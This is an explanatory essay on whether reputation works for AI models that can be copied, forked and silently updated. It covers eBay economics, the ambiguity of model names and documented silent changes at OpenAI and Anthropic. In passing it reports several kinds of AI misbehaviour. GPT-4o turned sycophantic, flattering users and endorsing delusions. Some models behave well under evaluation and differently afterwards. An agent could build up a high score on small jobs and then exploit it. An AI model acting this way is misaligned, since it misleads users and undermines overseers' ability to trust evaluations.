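# Reputation and Track Records for AI Models That Can Be Copied, Forked and Silently Updated

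## How does reputation work among people, and what does an AI model's name refer to?

An agent's reputation is what others believe about it because of its past conduct, and act on when they deal with it. Reputation is based on a track record, the recorded outcomes of earlier dealings, such as whether a borrower repaid or a parcel arrived. When people rely on someone's reputation, they take for granted that the person who behaved well last year is the same person they are dealing with today.

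AI models fit that assumption badly. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can run as thousands of copies at once. Its developer can change it without changing its name. If the developer publishes the model's files, other people can alter them and release the result as their own model. People still call these models reliable or careless, and choose among them partly based on what earlier users report. How much sense this makes depends on how reputation works among people and what an AI model's name refers to.

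### Prediction and discipline

Reputation has two functions. It helps others predict how someone will behave, and it makes misconduct costly for the person who commits it.

Economists connect these functions with two things that a customer cannot see, hidden information and hidden action. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) uses a restaurant as one example. A new diner cannot tell whether the chef has talent. This is hidden information, and each meal teaches diners something about a trait that the chef did not choose and cannot change, which economists call the chef's type. But a talented chef can also save money on ingredients, which is hidden action. Past meals matter here for a different reason, because diners who eat badly can stay away, and a chef who expects this has a motive to buy fresh fish.

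In most real cases, reputation both helps people predict quality and encourages better quality, but it can do one without the other. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis mention that they skipped the film *Gigli* after largely negative reports. The reports helped them predict whether they would enjoy the film, but couldn't improve it because it was already complete.

Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, uses a numerical example to explain how reputation disciplines sellers. A buyer values an item at $25 and the price is $15. Shipping costs the seller $5, so an honest sale leaves each of them $10 better off. The buyer pays first, so a seller who cares only about profit will keep the $15 and send nothing if the two will never trade again. In that case, the buyer should pay only if 10p − 15(1 − p) ≥ 0, where p is the chance that the seller is honest. This means p must be at least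 60%.

If there is a second sale a month later and the buyer remembers the first, an opportunist who cheats at once gets $15 and no further business. One who delivers gets $10 now and can still cheat next month for $15. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, delivering pays when 10 + 15δ ≥ 15, that is, when δ is at least one third. The second sale also helps the buyer. Even if the buyer expects every opportunist to cheat immediately, trying a seller is worthwhile when the chance that the seller is honest is at least 3/7, about 43%, provided the buyer cares about the second month nearly as much as the first. This is because a bad first deal costs the buyer $15 once, while finding an honest seller brings two good deals.

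When the prospect of future business deters opportunists from cheating early, a clean record can be a poor predictor of later conduct. Both kinds of seller deliver in the first month, so the record no longer shows which kind the buyer has met, and the opportunist cheats in the last month.

The same loop works between strangers if reports of a seller's conduct reach later customers. The reports change what those customers believe, and their beliefs determine how much business the seller gets. Such reports are necessary on the auction site eBay, where 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months, according to data cited in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003). Buyers could rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay showed the seller's net score on every listing. Tadelis cites work by Cabral and Hortaçsu finding that a seller's weekly sales growth drops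 from plus 5% to minus 8% after a first negative rating.

A change in eBay's rules gives some idea of whether ratings work mainly by driving out bad sellers or by making sellers try harder. Sellers used to answer bad ratings with bad ratings of the buyer, so many buyers kept quiet. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) found that buyers became more satisfied afterwards, but sellers did not leave the site in greater numbers. If franker ratings had helped mainly by driving out bad sellers, more sellers should have left, so it seems that those who stayed made more effort.

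### What a good name is worth

Sellers with long records may also write better listings or stock better goods, so the value of the record can't be measured from prices alone. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, addressed this with a randomised experiment. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He opened seven new seller accounts. Over twelve weeks he offered 200 pairs of postcard lots, matched by subject and value, and randomly assigned one lot of each pair to his established account and the other to a new one. The two lots ran in different weeks so that bidders would not notice the match. Packing, shipping and correspondence were equally good for all the accounts.

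Resnick and colleagues excluded two pairs because Swanson had listed them at unequal starting prices. In the other 198, the lots under the established name sold 63% of the time and those under the new names 56%. They estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name, a little over a dollar at the median price of $14.99. The estimate passes a one-sided significance test (p = 0.044), but its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to more than double the estimate. Part of the difference may also come from personal memory rather than the public score, because buyers who had rated Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidder-lot combinations under the established name and 11% under the new ones.

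In a follow-up with 35 more pairs, the team gave some of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. Their main conjecture is that most bidders never clicked through to the detailed ratings. If so, the ratings could neither help those bidders predict how a seller would behave nor give the seller a reason to behave well.

The same man sold through all eight accounts, so buyers who held back from the new ones were allowing for a risk that did not exist here. They could not know this, because the record was attached to the name and they could not tell who the seller was.

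### How often must people know whom they are dealing with?

Evolutionary biologists study a version of the same loop called indirect reciprocity, in which I help you and a third party who hears of it later helps me. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* describes the standard set-up, the donation game, in which one player can give up an amount c to provide another with a larger benefit b. A player always keeps more by refusing, although everyone does better if everyone helps.

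Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, and Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, give a simple condition under which helping can hold its own. Let q be the chance that a player knows a partner's reputation, and suppose that people help unless they know the partner to be someone who refuses. A helper in this population pays c and receives b, for a net gain of b − c. A refuser pays nothing and collects b only from those who have not heard, which gives b(1 − q) on average. Helping does better when b − c > b(1 − q), and this reduces to

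q > c/b.

If a favour costs the helper 2 and is worth 10 to the recipient, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. When players know their partner's reputation 30% of the time, helpers earn 8 and a refuser earns 7. When they know it only 10% of the time, helpers still earn 8 but a refuser earns 9, so helping dies out.

The formula is deliberately simple. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* adds that a population also needs a suitable social norm, with one rule for how to treat people of a given reputation and another for how each act changes the reputation of the person who did it. The second rule determines, for example, whether refusing to help a known cheat counts against you. Reputation has other preconditions too, including one that is already part of q and easy to overlook. Because q is the chance of knowing *this* partner's reputation, information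 about a different agent with the same name doesn't count toward it.

One seller in the postcard experiment traded under eight names, but with AI models the more common problem is that a single name covers many things. Following a model from its training to its users helps show how this happens.

### From training to the user

A language model is a program with adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. During training, the developer has the program predict vast amounts of text and then practise responding to requests, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the results. The final numbers are called the weights. They define the model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run an exact copy.

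A version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights released under a dated or numbered name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind an identifier such as claude-opus-4-8 stay the same for as long as the identifier exists, and that an updated model gets a new identifier. An alias is a name that the provider may point at different versions over time. Aliases and snapshots can look alike. In Anthropic's own API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic says confusion about this is common.

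Other aliases move often. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that OpenAI moved chat-latest, the name for the newest model available to ChatGPT's paying users, to a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends snapshots to customers who want consistent behaviour, but the only snapshot it lists for chat-latest is the alias itself.

When a user starts a conversation, the provider runs a copy of the model's weights on the text. A running copy that handles one conversation or task is called an instance. The company that offers the service usually puts a system prompt before the user's words, with standing instructions that the user may never see. It may also connect tools, such as web search or code execution, and a memory of earlier conversations. The model runs alongside other software: a router that directs each request, classifiers that screen for dangerous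 content, and a sampling procedure that picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes changes such components and that users may notice small differences in behaviour even though the weights have not changed.

Users interact with a configuration, which consists of the model's weights, system prompt, tools, memory, settings and routing. A silent update is a change to the configuration that the provider does not tell users about. Providers sometimes give a configuration its own name. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI released gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare, which combines an existing model with software for clinical questions and uses a dedicated index of medical sources when it searches the web.

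A developer with closed weights keeps the weights file private and sells access to the model, directly or through cloud companies. A developer with open weights publishes the file and then cannot recall it or control what others do with their copies. People usually fine-tune a copy, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to add or remove a skill or manner. Developers also fine-tune their own models. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned o4-mini to make codex-mini-latest for use in a coding tool. Some people merge the weights of several models into one. Developers can also distill a model by training a new one on its outputs, which requires access to the outputs but not to the weights. Models made in any of these ways are called derivatives, and a model's lineage is the chain of models it came from.

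### What "Claude" can mean

Suppose an accountant tells a colleague that Claude gets depreciation wrong. Anthropic's *Models overview* defines Claude as a family of models and compares Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The price of reading a million tokens (fragments of words) ranges from $10 for Fable to as little as 10 cents for Haiku. If the accountant was using Haiku, the error is weak evidence about Fable.

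If the accountant says "Opus", that narrows it to a line of models that includes Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and several successors. "Opus 4.8" refers to one set of weights, but the accountant may have used it at a low or a high effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer. An administrator can disable web search for a whole organisation, so one office may get current tax rules from the web while another, with the same model, gets whatever the training data contained. The accountant may have used Anthropic's own app, or bookkeeping software whose maker wrote its own system prompt and reaches the model through Amazon or Google. The complaint may also be about a single instance that misread a badly scanned ledger.

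The colleague now has a report about something called Claude and a decision to make about something called Claude, but cannot be sure the two are similar enough for the report to help. This makes it hard to use reputation for prediction. Using it for discipline raises a different problem. Swanson risked losing sales if he cheated, and he could choose not to. A version with fixed weights is in some ways closer to *Gigli*, because complaints cannot improve it, although they may reach Anthropic, which can change the configuration or release a successor. Which of these should the accountant's complaint count against, and would it have consequences for anyone who could do better next time?

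## Are AI agents the kind of thing that can have a reputation?

The accountant's complaint about Claude has to count against something. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that when a complaint is about an AI agent, there is nothing for it to count against. An agent here is a language model that software equips with instructions, tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks, such as booking travel or managing investments. Several groups want to give agents ratings and transaction histories like those of eBay sellers, so that strangers can decide which ones to trust. Hu and colleagues think such ratings would mislead people, because reputation depends on facts about humans that are not true of agents.

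### Eight preconditions and four features

Hu and colleagues draw eight preconditions of reputation from biology, game theory, economics and earlier research on software agents. They think humans meet all eight because human bodies persist, suffer and are hard to duplicate. They identify four features of language-model agents that each leave several of the preconditions unmet.

| Precondition | What it requires | Features that break it, according to Hu and colleagues |
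|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The agent that earned the record is the one people deal with now | Modular assembly, free copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour, at least within limits | Fluid persona, modular assembly |
| Iteration | The same parties keep dealing with others | Fluid persona, modular assembly |
| Memory | Both the agent and the community remember what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
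| Observability | Third parties see the behaviour or hear reliable reports of it | Fluid persona, modular assembly |
| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts the agent | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Modular assembly, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see what happens to offenders and adjust | Detachable memory, free copying |

Because agents are modular, an operator can change their parts separately. The operator might replace Claude with GPT, rewrite the system prompt or remove a tool, while the agent keeps its name and ratings. One named agent may also consist of several models, one of which assigns tasks to the others.

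A model's persona is fluid because the model can play many characters, and both training and the prompt affect which one users see. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. In other research they cite, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.

An agent's memory is detachable because the model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a bad outcome does not change them. Anything the agent remembers is kept in a separate store that the operator can edit or wipe. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it is being punished. The agent may produce contrite text, but the lesson is lost when the context resets.

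AI agents are easy to copy. An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical one within seconds, and a rival can imitate a trusted model by collecting its outputs.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation fails in four ways:

- Identifiability fails because ratings attach to a name or a wallet address, while behaviour depends on the configuration behind it.
- Predictability fails because behaviour shifts with personas and updates, and some models behave well under evaluation and differently afterwards.
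- Credibility fails because an agent can earn a high score on thousands of small jobs within hours and then exploit it on one large job. The score makes people delegate more to the agent, and it draws blame away from the operator.
- Rehabilitability fails because the agent carries no fear of punishment from one session to the next, cannot suffer, comes back as a new copy after removal, and does not grow morally when engineers retrain it.

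### The comparison with dissociative identity disorder

Hu and colleagues compare giving an AI agent a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. In both cases, they say, the record is attached to a name, but a different actor may be using that name each time.

Courts have long struggled to decide whether one alter of a person with dissociative identity disorder must answer for what another did. They have moved among three approaches identified by the legal scholar Elyn Saks: treating each alter as a responsible person, treating alters as symptoms, or holding the body responsible. Hu and colleagues think AI agents are a harder case because agents lack even a shared body. They respond to the objection that the comparison trivialises the disorder by saying that they are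 comparing problems of governance, not anyone's suffering.

The comparison works better for blame than for prediction. A criminal court has to decide who deserves punishment, but a lender may only want to know whether the next payment will arrive. If several alters have used one account and its payments have always arrived on time, the history is useful to the lender as long as the pattern continues.

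### What prediction requires

To predict something's behaviour, people need it to persist and behave fairly steadily, and they need to observe it and remember what they saw. It need not remember anything or have anything to lose, which is why a film such as *Gigli* can have a reputation. Hu and colleagues answer the objection from product reviews by pointing out that manufacturers are liable for defects and that products, unlike agents, are materially stable. Of these two differences, only stability matters for predicting behaviour, though liability matters for disciplining it.

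Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a rating service that acts as a community's shared memory. An agent looks up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and rates it afterwards. Each rating loses half its weight every three days, so a score drifts back towards a neutral 0.5 unless new ratings arrive. This limits the damage from outdated ratings when the thing they describe changes.

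In simulations, Cairn's scores for error-prone agents ended up within 0.017 of their true success rates on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some simulated agents answered correctly for a while and then always wrongly. Cairn detected 95% of these before the run ended, but only after they had done some harm. The scores became useless once honest raters lost their majority. No simulated agent returned under a new name, so the results don't show that Cairn could handle this.

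Cairn can track a thing that behaves steadily, but does an agent with a fixed configuration behave steadily? In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents running the same model decided how many tokens to contribute to a common pool. When the agents had no manager and no communication, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen never. Knowing which model an agent ran would have made its behavior in that setting much easier to predict.

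*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in social games, changing one detail at a time. Presenting the same information differently, for example as a table instead of a sentence, shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes of substance, such as a selfish persona or a moral framing, shifted it in 56 of 111. Most of the shifts therefore came from changes that would also matter to a person, but one model cooperated 58 percentage points less when two actions appeared in the opposite order.

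Behaviour can also change during a conversation. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs an incident in which an agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped speaking as Paul even though it still had the memory of speaking as him. The experiments used the same model snapshot throughout, so fixed weights were not enough to maintain the persona.

A record can be useful without perfect consistency. People behave differently when tired or among friends, and their reputations average over this variation. Hu and colleagues reply that human variation is different in kind, because nobody can copy a person, reset them or secretly replace them with someone else under the same name. These differences are real, but they raise doubts about whether an agent still has the same configuration, and fixing and identifying the configuration removes much of that doubt.

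Some research on personas also points towards stability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters in early training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users deal with. Hu and colleagues object that a character engineers must maintain is a configuration, not a self. They also doubt that better alignment would solve the problem, since operators could still swap parts and make copies. But people can predict a configuration's behaviour whether or not it has a self.

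Copying can make an AI agent's track record more informative than a person's. If a thousand copies of one configuration each do ten jobs a day, they produce 10,000 daily outcomes from the same weights and instructions. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 jobs would show up about ten times on the first day, while a person with the same fault rate doing ten jobs a day would take 100 days, on average, to show it once. The advantage is smaller if the jobs are all alike, because 10,000 easy jobs reveal little about how the agent would do on a hard one.

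### What discipline requires

Reputation can discipline someone only if they expect future dealings, lose something when their record turns bad, and can't escape by taking a new name. Pain plays no part in Tadelis's example, where an opportunistic seller delivers because a second sale is worth more than cheating now. Hu and colleagues nonetheless add that exclusion must hurt, citing research that links social exclusion to the brain regions involved in physical pain.

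Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that a sanction can deter an agent if it interferes with the agent's goals and the agent learns of it. Agents already change their approach when a tool is missing or a method is too slow, and they expect competent agents to take legal penalties and damage to reputation into account in the same way. An agent doesn't need to be conscious to respond like this. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) likewise propose assigning obligations to AI systems without first settling whether they are conscious.

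If this is right, fixed weights don't rule out deterrence. An agent can respond to a penalty it has never suffered if it has learned, from training or from text in its context, which actions are penalized.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with the donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. They told agents to maximise their own long-term rewards and let recipients post public comments about donors. If the game has no fixed end, cooperation can hold when γ ≥ c/b, where c/b is again the cost of a favour divided by its benefit and γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps when it comes one round later. Public comments increased cooperation. Models trained to reason at length helped when a good reputation would increase their rewards and refused when it would not, while some chat models helped even when it was against their own interest.

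However, Zhu and colleagues gave their agents lasting identities, memories and a shared log of comments. Agents on the open internet may have none of these, which is also why Hu and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment. Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that an agent can respond to reputation without a body, but it doesn't show that agents on the open internet will.

Other experiments give mixed results. Bin Tareaf had models accept or refuse shares of 100 points in a game where refusing earned 40, so a model following the incentive would refuse any share below 40. Only one of the twelve models used that cutoff, and it was the only one trained for reasoning. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage did not affect agents the way it affects people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the best conventional models contributed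 about as much to a common pool as humans did, but they preferred rewarding others to punishing them. Sensitivity to sanctions seems to vary between models, so developers would have to test for it.

Even if an instance does not respond to a bad reputation, its developer might, because losing customers gives the developer a reason to retrain the model. Hu and colleagues say retraining is a technical process, not moral growth. But an accountant who uses the model needs it to calculate depreciation correctly next year, which does not require moral growth.

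Hu and colleagues accept that pressure on an operator works when the operator can be identified. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the human at the end of the chain may take the blame for something they couldn't understand or control. Some agents may have no human behind them. When critics point out that corporations have reputations without having bodies, Hu and colleagues reply that shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. They thereby concede that reputation can discipline an entity without a body if the people behind it have something to lose, and AI companies also have shareholders and employees.

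Arbel and colleagues also think that holding humans responsible is not enough. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but could not punish the employee, who knew the plan and could most easily have stopped. But punishing an agent requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, with Anna blamed for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, only punishing both will deter them. Copies of a model raise the same problem, since they may share one goal or pursue the separate goals of different users.

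Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold the money and computing power its agents need, so a fine would set back the agents' goals. They expect the managing agents to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and they expect badly organised companies to run out of resources. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea but say it restructures liability without giving the agent itself a reputation.

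### Constraints set in advance

Hu and colleagues prefer monitoring agents to trusting them. They propose to bind an agent's identity cryptographically to its model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. Software would compare the agent's actions with a declared specification, and automatic controls would restrict or stop the agent if it deviated. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, discusses a related proposal, designing agents to refuse to break the law. One difficulty he raises is that the law places duties on persons, and agents are not persons.

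Constraints can prevent harmful acts, even by an agent with no history. But they can only enforce rules that someone has specified. Software can block a payment above a limit much more easily than it can tell whether tax advice is good, and users' experience can help with judging the advice.

Binding would also make reputation more useful. Resetting a record after a change makes sense only if the record was informative beforehand. Hu and colleagues leave open how small a change should trigger a reset. If every new memory counts, an agent that remembers its conversations will lose its record after each one. They grant that continual learning, which would let experience alter the weights, might help agents learn from sanctions, but it would create a similar problem by continually changing their behaviour.

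### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for anonymous agents, because outsiders cannot see the configuration and the operator can abandon the name. A familiar manner doesn't help much, since a coherent persona does not establish which lineage produced the behaviour, as *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) points out. Reputation can still deter such an agent from cheating if its name is worth more than the gain from cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this condition.

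Hidden changes are still a concern with named commercial models, but a dated snapshot at least fixes the weights. The company cannot easily abandon a name as well known as Claude, and it can lose customers over a model's bad behavior even if no instance remembers that behavior. Such a name can therefore give users some basis for predicting how the model will behave, and give the company, though not the model, some incentive to keep that behavior good.

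Reputation is more useful for predicting an open-weight model's behavior than for disciplining it. A user who keeps the published file can run the same weights for years, and other people's results with that file remain relevant. But a hosting service may run an altered copy under the same name, so the user has to know which file is in use. Complaints may persuade the developer to improve the next release, but the developer cannot correct the copies people already have.

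## What can change behind an unchanged model name, and can outsiders tell?

A provider can keep a model's name the same while retraining its weights, rewriting its system prompt, lowering its effort setting, changing how the provider's computers round numbers, sending requests to different servers or deleting part of the model's memory. Each of these has happened at a large developer since 2025.

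### Six changes and how long they lasted

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers.

| Layer | What changed | Start | Fix or reversal | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
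| Weights | OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 |
| Routing | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| Numerical precision | New code for picking words sometimes dropped the likeliest one | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| Reasoning effort | The default in Claude Code went from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Notice in the product, then 23 April 2026 |
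| Memory | Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
| System prompt | Claude Code told the model to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the only one of the six that changed the weights. It made the model sycophantic, so the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause this, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If OpenAI is right, user ratings, a natural basis for a reputation, helped make the model worse.

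OpenAI's automated evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports from users that ChatGPT was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. Someone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT all week would have received responses from the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised prompt, and then the old weights again. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected users to find the change subtle, and it promised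 to announce subtle changes in future.

On 5 August 2025, a routing bug at Anthropic began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Among customers who used the model through Amazon's cloud, the share peaked at 0.18% of requests. Two people could therefore review Sonnet 4 in the same week and reach different conclusions, even if both accurately described what they had seen.

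The precision problem arose in the step where software picks each next token from the probabilities the model has computed. Anthropic computed these with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, moved some operations to 32 bits. Different operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes dropped that token from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers replaced the workaround with what they believed was a proper fix, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for Opus 3 after users reported problems consistent with it. It could never reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid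 the change there too.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month because the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic denies that it ever reduces quality because of demand. The developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the detailed account but thought the company's reputation for serving its models reliably had suffered. His criticism concerned how Anthropic runs its servers, which fits the facts better than a complaint about Sonnet 4 would.

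In spring 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. A dialog box explained the change to users, and most stayed on the new default. But many found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default after 34 days.

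According to Anthropic, this was not a silent update. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Quietly Reduced Thinking Power Without User Notice* (2026) quotes an X post from 12 April claiming that Anthropic did it "all without telling users". Anthropic had reversed the change five days earlier. A dialog box evidently doesn't reach everyone who will later talk about the product, and people can keep talking about a configuration after it is gone.

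The memory fault came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers took more than a week to find it.

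Anthropic also tested its new system prompt for several weeks before release and saw no decline. The prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 words in a final answer. After complaints, Anthropic removed the prompt line by line and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

None of this affected customers who reached the models through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the weights had not changed. A programmer's complaint about Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in late March was therefore poor evidence of how well the model worked in bookkeeping software that called it through the API.

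A provider may not have approved the change, so its promise to keep a configuration fixed is only as reliable as its control over the people who can edit it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of X met a version of Grok, xAI's model, with a modified system prompt. xAI's side blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

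### People also complain about models that have not changed

In both of Anthropic's episodes, engineers had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary grumbling. Users have said that models were getting worse for as long as chatbots have been popular, but for some years they had little systematic evidence. The best-known early evidence was a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which found that the March and June versions of the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks. Chauvin and colleagues object that the two versions were explicitly different. The study showed that an update can change behaviour a good deal, but not that a provider had altered a model that was supposed to stay fixed.

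People complain when a model falls short of what they expected, so complaints can also increase because expectations have risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it.

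Chen and colleagues kept only the votes on pairs of fixed models, meaning dated snapshots and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

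They describe a vote with a simple model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and let r be the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r.

Suppose the first answer is worth 5 to a voter and the second is worth 7. If r is 6, the voter picks the second answer. If r rises to 8, the voter rejects both, even though neither answer has changed and the second is still better. The Arena votes follow this pattern. In 2024, more voters rejected both answers, but those who chose one still picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time.

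Chen and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations for the rise. Harder questions don't account for it, because it was still 1.57 points a month after adjustments for language, content, difficulty and length of conversation, and 1.30 for easy English prompts. Secret changes to providers' snapshots should not have affected pairs of open-weight models, but these showed a rise of 2.12 points. A change in who votes doesn't account for it either, because individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

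The direction of the drift is better established than its size. Half the votes concern pairs that Arena tested for about two months or less, and the few pairs with more than six months of votes show a smaller rise of 1.10 points. The log identifies voters by network address, which several people can share, and contains no text, so nobody can check how the prompts differed. It also doesn't show why people became harsher. Better models may have raised their standards, but the models on Arena improved at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew over those months would fit the data equally well.

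User ratings therefore give providers a reason not to keep a model fixed. A provider that keeps a snapshot fixed makes its track record easier to interpret, but can expect its scores to fall. Of the 18 fixed models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections, so a rating service that followed each one separately would have concluded that nearly all of them had got worse. Discarding old ratings, as Cairn does, would stop a service from mixing old standards with new ones, but an unchanged model's score would still fall.

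Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the drift was common to almost all of them. To correct each model's results, Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it. This cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A rating service could make the same correction by keeping a few unchanged models in its pool as a reference.

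Reference models would also make complaints more useful for detecting changes. If users suddenly become less happy with one model but not with the reference models, the provider has probably changed something. Users complained about the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, far faster than their standards drift. A fault in 0.8% of requests would still be hard to detect. Ratings can also miss a change for the worse, since users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before launch rated it well.

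### Detecting a change with a one-letter prompt

Outsiders can avoid the problem of shifting standards by testing whether a model's output has changed instead of asking whether people like it. Chauvin and colleagues do this with log probabilities, which some APIs return along with the text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the log probability is the logarithm of that probability. A user who compares these numbers over time can detect a change that would rarely show in the text.

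The numbers vary a little even if nothing has changed. A provider processes each request in a batch with other people's, and successive requests may run on different machines, both of which disturb the arithmetic. The test therefore compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" to the API ten times. Each time, request one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
2. Later, do the same thing ten more times.
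3. For each candidate token, average its log probability within each group of ten.
4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens. This gives S = (1/n) Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|.
5. Shuffle the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and compute S again. Repeat this many times.

If the model hasn't changed, the real grouping is no different from a random one, so many of the shuffles will give an S at least as large as the real grouping's. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do. If it is very small, the model has probably changed.

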